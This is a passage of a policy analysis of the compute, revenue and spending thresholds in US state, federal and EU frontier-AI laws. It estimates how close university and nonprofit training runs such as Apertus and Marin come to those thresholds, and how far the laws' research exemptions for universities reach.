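The $10 million condition on fine-tuning would have excluded no one at first. At $2 an hour, 3 × 10^25 operations cost about $42 million, and the hourly price would have had to fall below 48 cents to bring that under $10 million.

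SB 53 has no cost test, so it will apply to cheaper projects as computing prices fall, though its duties are much lighter than SB 1047's. A university that trained a frontier model for $35 million would be a frontier developer under SB 53 but would have had no duties under SB 1047. Li's prediction that academics would eventually be covered therefore fits the law California passed better than the bill she was criticising.

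A dollar threshold has drawbacks too. Developers pay very different prices for the same computing, and Bommasani and colleagues think monetary cost is difficult to calibrate across developers. Using an average market price partly solves this, but someone has to choose the market and the chips. The joint test also exempts capable models that were cheap to train, which is a weakness if the purpose is to prevent catastrophes and not just to spare small developers.

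### Revenue

SB 53 originally had a compute test but no revenue test. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a July hearing analysis, describes an amendment that limited the bill to developers with more than $100 million in annual gross revenue. The amendment was meant to avoid burdening smaller start-ups. Anthropic had recently referred to the same figure in its own transparency proposal.

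By September legislators had raised the revenue threshold to $500 million. The same committee's second analysis, also called *SB 53* (2025), lists this among several changes made "to address opposition concerns". The July version exempted developers below the threshold from all duties, but the final law exempts them only from the heavier ones. A nonprofit lab with a modest income would therefore have been better off under the July version.

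The enacted test is based on the combined gross revenue of the developer and its affiliates in the preceding calendar year. Affiliates are bodies that control the developer, are controlled by it, or share an owner with it. For an AI company, revenue is a rough measure of how many customers it has and how many lawyers it can afford. But large research universities take in billions of dollars a year from tuition, hospital patients and research grants, and almost none of this money is available for training language models or writing safety frameworks.

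SB 53 doesn't define gross revenue, so it is unclear whether gifts and endowment income count. For the biggest universities this hardly matters, since tuition and patient fees alone can exceed $500 million. A hospital the university controls counts as an affiliate. The University of California is a single legal corporation, so if the law applies to it at all, a research group at its smallest campus would be treated as having the revenue of all ten campuses.

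One frontier training run could therefore put such a university straight into the heavier tier, even though the two-tier structure is meant to be proportionate. A start-up could raise several billion dollars from investors, train much larger models and still stay in the lighter tier, because investment does not count as revenue.

Before the legislature settled on a $500 million revenue threshold, Bommasani and colleagues advised against general tests of a developer's size, partly because such tests might apply to huge companies in other industries that were only trying out AI. They did not mention universities, but a university with a hospital is a clear example of the same problem, since a revenue test may not separate AI work from the rest of an organisation's business. They also objected that size tests could miss small organisations, which can build influential and risky models, as the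 Chinese company DeepSeek had shown.

Whether a project is covered could depend on how universities organise it. If several universities set up a separate nonprofit corporation to train a model, and none of them controls it, probably only the corporation's own revenue would count. If one university owned the laboratory outright, that university's revenue would count too.

### Spending on AI

The federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), comes closer to measuring the right thing. A large frontier developer must have had gross revenues above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI-related development expenditures. A very large one must have had more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending. Both tests include affiliates, cover the previous 36 months and are recalculated on the first day of every month.

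Any research university would meet the $50 million test, so its tier would depend on spending. The spending threshold of a billion dollars over three years averages about $333 million a year, and the full billion would pay for seven training runs at the American compute threshold if a chip-hour costs $2. A university that did one such run would be a frontier developer with only basic duties.

The bill counts money "paid or incurred" for developing, training, fine-tuning, modifying, securing or evaluating AI. Free computing time on a state-owned cluster would probably not count, since the university would have paid nothing for it, whereas SB 1047 would have priced that time at the market rate. "Development" is a broad term that might include the salaries of everyone who builds AI systems anywhere in the institution. Even so, no university seems likely to reach $333 million a year soon.

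A developer must meet both thresholds to count as a large frontier developer, so a company with no product and almost no revenue could spend $3 billion on training and still not qualify.

The bill's entry test also differs slightly from California's, in that it applies to models "made available or used in interstate or foreign commerce". American courts interpret that phrase broadly, so the bill would probably cover a model that researchers shared with colleagues in another state. Coverage is less certain for a model that never left the campus.

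### Europe's lower line

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, if its training used more than 10^25 operations in total. Its provider then has extra duties, including model evaluations, risk mitigation, incident reporting and cybersecurity. By Pistillo and Villalobos's count, around 20 models seemed to be above this threshold at the end of 2024, and no known model was above 10^26.

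A model above the threshold is only presumed to pose systemic risk, so its provider can argue that it does not. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. Bommasani and colleagues list some of the criteria it may use, such as the size of the model and its dataset, the cost of training, benchmark results, and whether the model has at least 10,000 registered business users. A panel of scientists can alert the Commission to models below the threshold that may pose systemic risk.

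The act's ordinary duties for general-purpose models start at a much lower compute threshold. Commission guidelines from July 2025 suggest treating a model that generates text as general-purpose once its training compute exceeds 10^23 operations. That much compute costs about $140,000 at $2 a chip-hour, so this is the only threshold here that a typical research group could cross with a typical grant. Exemptions for scientific research and open-source releases relieve much of the burden.

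### Fine-tuning and distillation

Most academics who train large models start from someone else's weights, so it matters whether they must count the computing operations used to produce those weights. SB 53's definition of a frontier developer suggests that they need to count only their own, because it refers to compute that "the person has used, or intends to use". Read alone, however, the law's rule that the total includes later modifications might make a student who spends an afternoon fine-tuning a company's frontier model the developer of another one.

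That reading protects academics but leaves a gap. If one company trained a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and another added 2 × 10^25, the result would be a frontier model because the total exceeds 10^26, but neither company would be a frontier developer because neither used that many operations itself.

The FRONTIER Act is less clear. It refers to an entity that has trained a frontier model "using a quantity of computing power" above the threshold, but does not specify that the entity itself must have used all of that power. The sensible interpretation is the same as in California, but a clarifying amendment would help research groups that fine-tune frontier models.

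Other rules compare the compute used to modify a model with the compute used to train it. SB 1047's figure of 3 × 10^25 operations was 30% of the smallest training run it covered. The Commission's guidelines suggest that someone who modifies a model becomes its provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Pistillo and Villalobos would set the threshold at 15%, because in the data they examined, fine-tuning began to improve general performance measurably at about 14.4% of the original compute. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, 15% of the compute would cost around $21 million at $2 a chip-hour. An academic group that adapts a model for a few thousand dollars is far below all of these thresholds.

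Distillation, in which a developer trains a new "student" model on the outputs of an existing "teacher" model, is harder to deal with. The student picks up much of the teacher's ability with far less compute. Because the student has its own weights, SB 53 most naturally reads as counting only the compute used to train the student. Pistillo and Villalobos note that the EU act does not make clear whether reuse of a teacher below the threshold should count, and they recommend allowing for a reduction in compute of up to about tenfold. At tenfold, a distilled model trained with 10^25 operations would be treated like an ordinary model trained with 10^26.

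A tenfold correction would still leave most academic projects far below the American threshold. But counting the teacher model's whole training run toward the student's compute would automatically put any group that distilled a frontier model over the threshold.

### Pressure on the 10^26 line

Compute thresholds rest on the assumption that the most capable models are the ones with the largest training runs. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), reported in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released that year had used under 10^26 operations, including some that had advanced the frontier. In the LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) adds that Anthropic has confirmed that the figure includes reinforcement learning, as SB 53's total does.

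A Claude model below the compute threshold is not a frontier model under California's SB 53. The law does not require a transparency report for it and only encourages its developer to report safety incidents. Anthropic could still be a frontier developer because of a larger model, since Kaplan's statement concerns most, not all, of the company's models. But the law would not apply to much of what the company's customers use.

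Anthropic wants a lower training-compute threshold. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a threshold of 10^26 FLOPs could miss capable models and had already left an incident involving the model-sharing site Hugging Face outside regulation. Since June 2026 Anthropic has proposed 10^25 FLOPs for large developers' models. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently.

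The effect of such a change on academics depends on how the law defines a "large" developer. A run of 10^25 operations takes about 7 million chip-hours and costs $14 million at $2 an hour. That is a lot of money for a university, but a national research programme or a generous donor could provide it. If California lowered its compute threshold and kept the $500 million revenue test, a university with revenue above $500 million that spent $14 million on one model would have the same duties as a company that spends billions. Under the FRONTIER Act's definition of a large developer, the same university would be far below the threshold for the heavier tier.

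A lower threshold would also cover many more of the open-weight models that academics depend on. A model that uses 100 billion weights per token would pass 10^25 operations after about 17 trillion tokens of training. SB 53 does not restrict releases, so the immediate effect would be more transparency reports, which researchers might well welcome. The indirect burden on academics would become serious only if a state combined the lower threshold with something like SB 1047's ban on risky releases.

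A capability test would follow the risk more closely. It could cover the smaller, specialised models that Newsom worried about and leave out a large but weak model that academics trained to study training itself. But a developer can test a model only after building it, so it might discover its duties after spending its grant money. It might also have to pay for testing just to show that it was not covered, which a compute or spending test would not require. A group that fine-tuned an open-weight model already capable enough to meet the test would also be covered, unless the law excluded abilities the group had not added.

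Loss, the main subject of Kaplan's article, measures how well a model predicts text after the initial stage of training. Researchers can use it to forecast how strong the model will be, and OpenAI's chief scientist has suggested that companies adopt voluntary limits based partly on it. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it, and it does not reflect what a model learns in reinforcement learning.

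Spending tests burden academic developers the least. They exempt universities because universities have much less money than AI companies, regardless of what their models can do. That is defensible for expensive duties, such as annual audits, but much less so for a duty to report a dangerous incident. The FRONTIER Act accordingly uses spending only to decide who has the heavier duties.

### Who can change the numbers

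| Law or bill | Main figures | Who may change them |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | 10^26 operations and $100 million | A state agency from 2027 for compute, the legislature for the dollar figure |
| SB 53 | 10^26 operations, with a heavier tier above $500 million in revenue | The legislature, with yearly advice from the Department of Technology |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | 10^26 operations, with heavier tiers at $1 billion and $10 billion of AI spending plus revenue tests | An official in the Commerce Department, upwards only; Congress |
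| EU AI Act | Presumption of systemic risk above 10^25 operations | The European Commission, by delegated act |

An earlier draft of SB 53 would have let the attorney general change by regulation, from 2027, which developers the law covered. The attorney general could not have added less well-resourced developers without a new law, which would have protected most nonprofit labs but perhaps not a rich university. Legislators removed the power in September 2025, and the state's Department of Technology now only makes recommendations, the first of which are due by 1 January 2027.

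In preparing this advice, the department must consider input from academics, among others. It must also consider whether developers can tell before training if they will be covered, and whether outsiders can verify it. Under the statute, the definition of "large frontier developer" should fit "well-resourced" developers, and universities could reasonably argue that "well-resourced" should refer to resources available for AI. If Congress adopts a federal definition, the department must align its advice with that definition as far as SB 53's purposes allow, which could bring the spending test to California.

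Under the FRONTIER Act, the new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could raise the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending but could not lower them. The Under Secretary would have to consider an increase at least every two years and take account of advances in algorithmic efficiency. Those advances are the best reason to lower the compute threshold, since they allow developers to build equally capable models with fewer operations, but only Congress could lower it. A university outside the federal law when it took effect would therefore not be brought in by a regulator lowering the thresholds, although cheaper computing might still bring 10^26 operations within its budget.

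## How close academic and nonprofit models come to the thresholds

According to published figures, no university, nonprofit lab or public institute has yet trained a model that reaches the European threshold of 10^25 operations or the American threshold of 10^26. The closest model used about 6.3 × 10^24 operations, which is about 63% of the European threshold and 6% of the American one.

### The largest training runs

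That model is Apertus, which two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, released with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre in September 2025. According to *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, it has 70 billion weights and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, using about 6 million hours of chip time on 4,096 Nvidia chips. At $2 an hour, that time would have cost about $12 million, but the universities didn't have to rent it. *Apertus* (2025) acknowledges a grant of time on Alps, the centre's public supercomputer.

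The Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi released six models in September 2026. The largest has 375 billion weights but uses only about 24 billion of them for each token. According to the K2 Team's *K2-Horizon* (2026), the university also trained a 32-billion-weight model that uses all its weights for each token, and trained it on more text. Training the smaller model therefore took nearly twice as many operations as training the largest one.

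David Hall and Percy Liang started Marin at Stanford in 2024. The project has since moved to Open Athena, a nonprofit that employs all of Marin's full-time engineers. *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) reports that Marin's largest model finished pretraining on 5 November 2026, after 18 trillion tokens.

| Model | Developer and year | Weights (used per token) | Training tokens | Operations | Stated cost or chip time | Factor below 10^25 | Factor below 10^26 |
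|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 70B | ETH Zurich and EPFL, 2025 | 70 billion (all) | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | 6 million chip-hours | 1.6 | 16 |
| K2-Horizon 32B | MBZUAI, 2026 | 32 billion (all) | 23.8 trillion | 4.6 × 10^24 | – | 2.2 | 22 |
| Falcon 180B | Technology Innovation Institute, 2023 | 180 billion (all) | 3.5 trillion | 3.8 × 10^24 | 7 million chip-hours | 2.6 | 26 |
| Marin 535B | Open Athena, 2026 | 535 billion (23 billion) | 18 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 | 768 chips for about 80 days | 4 | 40 |
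| K2-Horizon 375B | MBZUAI, 2026 | 375 billion (24 billion) | 17 trillion | 2.4 × 10^24 | – | 4.2 | 42 |
| Marin 32B | Stanford and partners, 2025 | 32 billion (all) | 6.4 trillion | 1.2 × 10^24 | – | 8 | 81 |
| Olmo 3 32B | Allen Institute for AI, 2025 | 32 billion (all) | 5.8 trillion | 1.1 × 10^24 | $2.75 million | 9 | 90 |
| BLOOM | BigScience, 2022 | 176 billion (all) | 0.37 trillion | 3.9 × 10^23 | About €3 million | 26 | 260 |

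The operation counts are estimates from the usual rule of thumb, which seems accurate enough here. For the Marin model as planned, with 18.75 trillion tokens, the rule gives 2.6 × 10^24 operations, and Huxiu's *535B大模型“直播”训练三个月* (2026), a Chinese press report, gives about 2.7 × 10^24. The estimates leave out fine-tuning and reinforcement learning after the main training. For the Olmo 3 model, these took about 9 of the 56 days that *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports for the whole job, so including them would not bring any of these models near 10^26 operations.

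Developers' claims about model size can mislead readers about training compute, because they usually count weights. MBZUAI (2026) announced its new models as the largest fully open ones in history, meaning that their training data and code were released along with the weights. Apertus is also fully open, and training it took 2.6 times as many operations as training MBZUAI's flagship.

The European threshold is closer than it may appear from the table. MBZUAI's previous flagship, K2-V2, had 70 billion weights. Training a model of that size on the text the university used for its new 32-billion-weight model would have taken almost exactly 10^25 operations. The university's six new models together took about 9 × 10^24 operations, although the legal thresholds apply to each model separately.

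Training Apertus also took about twice as many operations as training either DeepSeek V3 or Kimi K2, two Chinese commercial models, judging by the weights and token counts in *Buy versus Build an LLM*. Ettinger and colleagues compared Apertus with an updated Olmo 3 on 16 benchmarks, and Olmo scored higher on 15 of them despite using far less training compute. The comparison is a little unfair because Olmo had learned to reason step by step before answering and Apertus had not. Still, the academic model nearest to a legal threshold is one of the weaker ones in the table, which supports the view that compute is a poor guide to risk.

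### How long the gap would take to close

BLOOM, which an international collaboration trained on a French public supercomputer, set the academic record for training compute in 2022. Falcon 180B raised the record about tenfold in 2023, and Apertus raised it by only another two-thirds in 2025. None of the 2026 models in the table used more compute than Apertus.

The record's growth rate depends heavily on the starting model. The record grew about 2.4-fold a year from BLOOM to Apertus, but only 1.3-fold a year from Falcon to Apertus. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that leading companies' training runs were growing four- to fivefold a year.

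A run of 10^26 operations at the efficiency of the Apertus run would take about 95 million chip-hours, or $190 million at $2 an hour. (The earlier figure of $140 million assumed that the chips reached 40% of their peak speed, and Apertus managed about 29%.) Suppose the record still stands at 6.3 × 10^24 at the end of 2026, and a dollar buys 40% more computing each year:

| Yearly growth in the largest academic run | Basis | Years to 10^25 | Years to 10^26 | Cost of the 10^26 run by then |
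|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold | Falcon to Apertus | 1.8 | 10.5 | $6 million |
| 1.4-fold | A constant budget | 1.4 | 8.2 | $12 million |
| 2.4-fold | BLOOM to Apertus | 0.5 | 3.2 | $65 million |
| 4.5-fold | Leading companies | 0.3 | 1.8 | $100 million |

If an academic developer's training compute grew 2.4-fold a year, it would pass 10^26 operations around the start of 2030, but only if the budget for its largest run rose by about 70% every year. To keep up with the companies, the budget would have to triple each year, and few research funders increase budgets at either rate.

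Money for academic training has come in occasional large awards. The Marin project had one full-time employee in mid-2025. Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) describes how one researcher kept that summer's run going on borrowed chips that other users could reclaim at any moment. Hall writes that the team had more or less exhausted what one person could do with borrowed infrastructure (Hall (2026), in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*). Open Athena then took the project on and enlarged the staff to ten. The foundation of Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, and his wife donated the computing for the 535-billion-weight model (Open Athena, *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched*, 2026). The added staff and computing roughly doubled the number of operations in Marin's largest run. The new model uses few of its weights per token, so its ability probably grew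 much more than the number of operations did.

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) received $152 million in 2025, with $75 million from the National Science Foundation and $77 million from Nvidia. The total is about the price of one training run above the American threshold, but it has to pay for shared research infrastructure. Ai2's *Open by design* (2026) puts more emphasis on how effectively researchers use and share the new cluster than on its size.

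The final training run may also account for only a small part of a project's cost. Ai2 estimates that exploratory work takes up 82% of a training effort in some cases. If that held for a $140 million run, the whole project would cost nearly $800 million. Marin's preparatory series of small models used much less, about 1% of the final run's compute according to Huxiu, though Marin could also draw on two earlier runs of about 10^23 operations each. A university has to pay for exploratory work even if a law counts only the operations used to train a single model.

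### What public computers could do

A group that can use a public supercomputer doesn't have to pay to rent chips, so its main limit is time. Alps has 10,752 of the chips that the Apertus team used, each with a peak of about 10^15 operations a second at 16-bit precision. At 30% of peak, the whole machine performs about 3.2 × 10^18 operations a second and would take about a year to reach 10^26 operations. JUPITER, the German machine that was Europe's first to reach a billion billion high-precision operations a second, has about 23,500 similar chips and would take between five and six months.

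| Machine | AI chips | 16-bit peak, operations per second | Share of 10^20 | Time for 10^26 operations at 30% of peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empire AI, first stage | About 100 | 10^17 | 0.1% | About 105 years |
| Stanford's Marlowe, the part used for one large run | 192 | 1.9 × 10^17 | 0.2% | 55 years |
| Alps, Switzerland | 10,752 | 1.1 × 10^19 | 11% | 1 year |
| Frontier, Oak Ridge National Laboratory | About 37,900 | 1.5 × 10^19 | 15% | 9 months |
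| JUPITER, Germany | About 23,500 | 2.4 × 10^19 | 24% | 5 to 6 months |
| Solstice, Argonne National Laboratory (planned) | 100,000 | 2.5 × 10^20 | 250% | 15 days |

These times are optimistic because 30% utilization is hard to reach on a new system. *Expert parallelism at hero scale* (Wojdyla, 2026) reports 21.5% for the large Marin run. At that rate, Marin's 768 chips would need nearly eight years to perform 10^26 operations.

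They also assume that one project has the whole machine, which hardly ever happens. The Swiss weather service runs its forecasts on the Alps supercomputer, and the Apertus team used fewer than half of its chips. Argonne National Laboratory used 256 of the more than 10,000 nodes on its Aurora supercomputer to train a language model with 2 billion weights, which took about 9 × 10^22 operations. Stanford's first dedicated "hero run" used 24 nodes with eight chips each, according to the university's *First Hero Run Concludes; Next Cycle Opens July 2* (2026).

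Public and private backers promised Empire AI, the New York consortium, more than $400 million in 2024. At rental prices, that would pay for two or three runs of 10^26 operations, but the money goes on a building, staff and several generations of equipment for many institutions. The consortium's second stage has a few hundred newer chips and would still need more than a decade for one such run.

California's CalCompute has no machine yet. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that if the cluster goes to the University of California, the university may accept private donations for it. That provision could matter more than the legislature's budget, because a gift like the one to Marin could start the project sooner than state money would.

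The National AI Research Resource, which the NSF has run as a pilot since January 2024, gives researchers time on computers that agencies and companies already own. A federal task force had asked for $2.6 billion over six years to build the full version. Even that sum, split among thousands of researchers, would pay for many small experiments but probably no frontier model, unless the managers reserved a large share for one.

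The Energy Department announced in October 2025 that Argonne would receive Solstice, a machine with 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. A project that had the whole machine for two or three weeks could train a frontier model. The federal government owns Argonne, but a company controlled by the University of Chicago runs it under contract. It is unclear whether Illinois's new law would apply to a model trained there, since states have limited power to regulate federal work, even when a contractor does it.

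### SB 1047's duty on cluster operators

SB 1047's duty to check customers would have applied to a university's computing cluster only if the cluster could train AI, its network carried more than 100 gigabits a second, and its theoretical maximum was at least 10^20 operations a second, according to the June 2024 text in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024).

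Almost every modern AI cluster would have met the network condition. *K2-Horizon* reports that each server MBZUAI used has eight connections of 400 gigabits a second. The capacity condition did protect universities, because at 16-bit precision it corresponds to about 100,000 H100 chips, roughly 500 times as many as Stanford used for its large run.

The definition did not specify a precision, however, which makes a large difference. At 8 bits, 50,000 H100s would be enough. Nvidia advertises double the speed by assuming that the chip can skip half the numbers in a calculation. At 8 bits and on that assumption, JUPITER reaches about 9.3 × 10^19, just under the limit, compared with 24% of it in the table. Blackwell chips can also calculate with 4-bit numbers, at roughly 10^16 operations a second each, so about 10,000 of them could have met a literal reading of "theoretical maximum", although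 nobody could train a large model at anything like that speed.

A university cluster of that size would cost several hundred million dollars, so the duty would have applied to a national laboratory or a statewide consortium long before it applied to an ordinary campus centre. It would have been fairly cheap to carry out, since few customers would have used enough computing to trigger it. For each of those customers, the operator would have had to check identity and purpose, assess whether the customer meant to train a covered model, keep records of network addresses and access times for seven years, and be able to shut the job down.

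Academic computing centres already do most of this. Researchers have to identify themselves and describe their project to get computing time, and the scheduling software can stop any job. The main additions would have been the seven-year log and the less familiar task of judging a colleague's intentions. SB 53 has no such duty, so the operator of a public cluster in California currently has obligations only if it also counts as the developer of a model.

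### Who might cross first

"CERN for AI" is a proposed public laboratory, modelled on the particle physics centre near Geneva, that would give scientists computers as large as those of AI companies. In February 2025, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen used the comparison for planned "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each. A facility of that size could train a model above the European threshold in days and one above the American threshold in a few weeks.

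It would be the most likely public body to cross either line, because it would exist for that purpose. But von der Leyen was describing partnerships with companies, which would probably want much of the computing time and might be the legal developers of the models they trained there. A laboratory founded by treaty, like CERN, might also have immunity from national courts, in which case ordinary enforcement would not work against it.

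LawZero, the Montreal nonprofit that Yoshua Bengio founded in June 2025 to build AI systems that are safe by design, started with about $30 million. If it had spent all of that on renting chips at $2 per chip-hour, it could have performed about 2 × 10^25 operations, twice the European threshold and a fifth of the American one, but it would have had no money left for salaries. Bengio has said that the group would start from existing open models, which makes a run of that size even less likely. At the same price, a safety nonprofit with $300 million could exceed the American threshold too, and some donors who fund this work could afford to give that much. LawZero could one day be subject to a law like SB 1047, which Bengio supported.

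Fine-tuning lets a small institution work with a very large model while adding very little compute. Ai2 (2025) reported in its December 2025 newsletter that it had used 256 chips to adapt Meta's Llama 3.1 model with 405 billion weights. Meta had trained that model with 3.8 × 10^25 operations. If Ai2's chips were H100s running at 40% of peak, they would have needed more than nine years to perform the 3 × 10^25 operations at which SB 1047 would have treated the result as a new covered model, and nearly four years to reach the European Commission's threshold of a third of the original compute.

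National programmes that adapt models to their own languages also fall far below these thresholds. According to *Buy versus Build an LLM*, Singapore's SEA-LION project continued training a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on 200 billion tokens. That took about 8 × 10^22 operations, less than 1/350 of SB 1047's figure. *Jais 3* (2026) describes a family of Arabic models that were built from the finished K2-Horizon models and score 9 to 35 points higher on Arabic tests. To bring the largest of the Arabic models to a total of 10^25 operations, its developers would have had to add about three times the computing MBZUAI originally used.

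A university would therefore cross the American threshold by fine-tuning only if a regulator also counted the original developer's operations.

Ai2's next model is another candidate, at least for the European threshold. *Introducing Olmo-core 3* (Wiggers, 2026) presents the software behind it as suitable for models with around a trillion weights. A model that size could still stay below the threshold of 10^25 operations. Kimi K2 also has a trillion weights but uses only 32 billion for each token, and a model built that way would pass the threshold only after training on about 52 trillion tokens, more than twice as many as any model in the table used.

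### Li's prediction

Some of the public investment that Li expected to bring academia under SB 1047 has since arrived. Ai2's award and Empire AI's budget each exceed the $100 million that a single training run had to cost for the bill to cover it. Neither has funded a model anywhere near that threshold, because their managers divided the money among many projects, as research funders normally do.

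Under SB 1047 itself, the prediction looks wrong for most plausible levels of funding. The most expensive recent academic run, Apertus, used about $12 million of computing at market prices. If academic budgets keep growing at the pace they did from BLOOM to Apertus, the first academic run of 10^26 operations will cost about $65 million, which is below the bill's $100 million threshold. Academic budgets would have to grow as fast as companies' for a run to cost $100 million by the time it reached the compute threshold.

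The prediction fits SB 53 better, but only for a much smaller group than "academia". A national laboratory with a machine like Solstice, or a nonprofit with a very rich donor, could train a frontier model before 2030 but might have little reason to. Several of the largest recent academic models use only a small fraction of their weights per token to get more ability from fewer operations, and even Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations.

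A change in the law could prove Li right much sooner than a change in funding could. Anthropic favours a threshold of 10^25 operations. A university would reach it by training a model the size of Apertus on as much text as MBZUAI used this year, and the computing would cost about $20 million.

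## Exemptions for universities, and whom they leave out

Under most of the American laws and bills, a university that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations would have the same kinds of duties as a company. Lawmakers who want to spare academics can exempt certain institutions, exempt research as an activity, or rely on a threshold that academics do not reach. New York combines the first two approaches, and the European Union exempts research. California, Illinois and the sponsors of the federal bill rely on the threshold.

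| Law or bill | What it exempts | Where the exemption ends |
|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act, New York | Accredited colleges and universities in the state; the Empire AI consortium | For colleges, at anything other than academic research on AI models |
| SB 53, California | Nothing specific to academics | – |
| SB 315, Illinois | Nothing specific to academics, but sharing a model mainly for research is not deployment | When research is no longer the main purpose of sharing |
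| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Nothing specific to academics | – |
| EU AI Act | Models solely for science; research before release; some paperwork for open-source models | At any other purpose; at release; at systemic risk |

### New York's wording

The New York State Senate's *Section 1426* (2026) exempts "accredited colleges and universities in New York state" from the RAISE Act to the extent that they are doing academic research "regarding artificial intelligence models". It also exempts the Empire AI consortium and a related institute, with no research condition. The consortium could apparently train a frontier model to process a state agency's paperwork and still have no duties under the act.

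The legislature originally passed a broader exemption. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) exempted accredited colleges and universities anywhere for any academic research. The 2026 rewrite narrowed this. Governor Hochul had signed the original act on condition that lawmakers agree to amend it, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), a comparison from before the rewrite, lists New York as exempting universities for academic research. That is still roughly right, but the exemption no longer covers a university in Boston.

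The phrase "regarding artificial intelligence models" could exclude some research. A computer science group that trains a frontier model to study how training works clearly qualifies. But if a biology department trains a general-purpose model to help it study proteins, a strict reader could say that the research is about proteins, not AI models.

The words "to the extent" can also mean that a university is exempt for some of its activities but not others. A model might be exempt while a laboratory studies it and covered once the university's hospital uses it to answer patients' questions. If the university were private and its revenue put it in the heavier tier, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* would then require it to have a frontier AI framework and a disclosure statement. It would also have to send the regulator summaries of its internal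 risk assessments, normally every three months, and pay a share of the regulator's running costs.

The act has no procedure for claiming the exemption, so a university would have to judge for itself whether it qualified. The regulator could help by using its rulemaking power to define academic research.

### Public and private universities

Even without an exemption, a public university may be outside a state's law because of how the law defines "person". New York and Illinois both end their definitions with "any other nongovernmental organization", which implies that everything listed before it is nongovernmental too. On that reading, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies to the University of Chicago and Northwestern but not to the University of Illinois. This reading is uncertain because both definitions include corporations, and many state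 universities are legally corporations.

California's SB 53 does not define "person", according to the full text in AGORA. Stanford is a person on any reading, but a court could decide either way on the University of California. California courts tend to read an undefined "person" as excluding government bodies where including them would interfere with their public powers. The legislature has also included such bodies expressly when it wanted to. *Cal. Health & Saf. Code § 78085* (2022), for example, defines a person to include the state and its agencies. But the university is a corporation, and publishing a short report about a model would hardly interfere with its powers.

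In the first finding of SB 53, the legislature praises California's "remarkable public and private universities", but the act does not exempt them. The act does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract, which could matter to the national laboratories that the University of California runs for the federal government.

The U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act applies to any "entity operating in interstate or foreign commerce" that trains a frontier model, and avoids the word "person". It does not define "entity" or exempt universities or nonprofits, so it would probably cover both Berkeley, which is public, and Stanford, which is private. That would be an improvement in one respect, since public ownership does not affect how dangerous a model is.

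The missing exemption would matter more to small nonprofit labs under the federal bill than under state law. In all three states, only large frontier developers face civil penalties for failing to publish a required document or report an incident. A small lab above the compute threshold would have duties but would not face those penalties for neglecting them. Under the federal bill, any frontier developer could face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, with each day counted as a separate violation. The Secretary of Commerce could also order any frontier developer, including a university, to stop training or using a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk.

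California, New York and Illinois do not count access given mainly for developing or evaluating a model as deployment, but Illinois also includes "researching" in this exception. Under the Illinois wording, a company could let a university study how an unreleased model reasons without first publishing a transparency report. In California or New York, the company would have to argue that the study was a form of evaluation. This small change helps with the indirect burden, which New York's exemption does not.

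### When Europe's research exclusions end

The EU Artificial Intelligence Act exempts research regardless of who does it. A public university gets no exemption for being public, because the act's definition of a provider includes public authorities. Under Recital 25, the act should respect freedom of science and not undermine research and development. Article 2 contains two exclusions for this purpose.

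Article 2(6) of the EU AI Act excludes models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. The exclusion has no compute limit, so a university could train a model with 10^26 operations, use it only for science and stay outside the act. But letting administrators use the model to draft letters would give it a second purpose.

Article 2(8) of the AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service, but not testing in real-world conditions. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, interprets the exemption as covering experiments, a model's initial training and later training to improve it. BDO's *Navigating the AI Act* notes that the act's definition of a general-purpose model has a matching exception for research and prototyping before release.

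One duty may still apply before release. A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will meet the 10^25 threshold, which can happen before training has finished. A university that planned to publish such a model could not safely wait until release to notify the Commission.

It is harder to say whether an academic release places a model on the market. Free distribution can count, but only "in the course of a commercial activity". The Commission's guidelines give uploading a model to a public repository as an example. A university could reasonably argue that posting weights alongside a scientific paper is not commercial activity, but relying on that argument for an expensive model would be risky.

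*Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) sets out the act's implications for researchers. *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms*, a position paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, argues that the act's obligations could apply in many more cases than the AI community realises. Conferences encourage authors to share code and models so that others can check their results, but sharing a model may end the research exclusion. The Swiss universities behind Apertus were cautious and developed it with the act's transparency obligations in mind.

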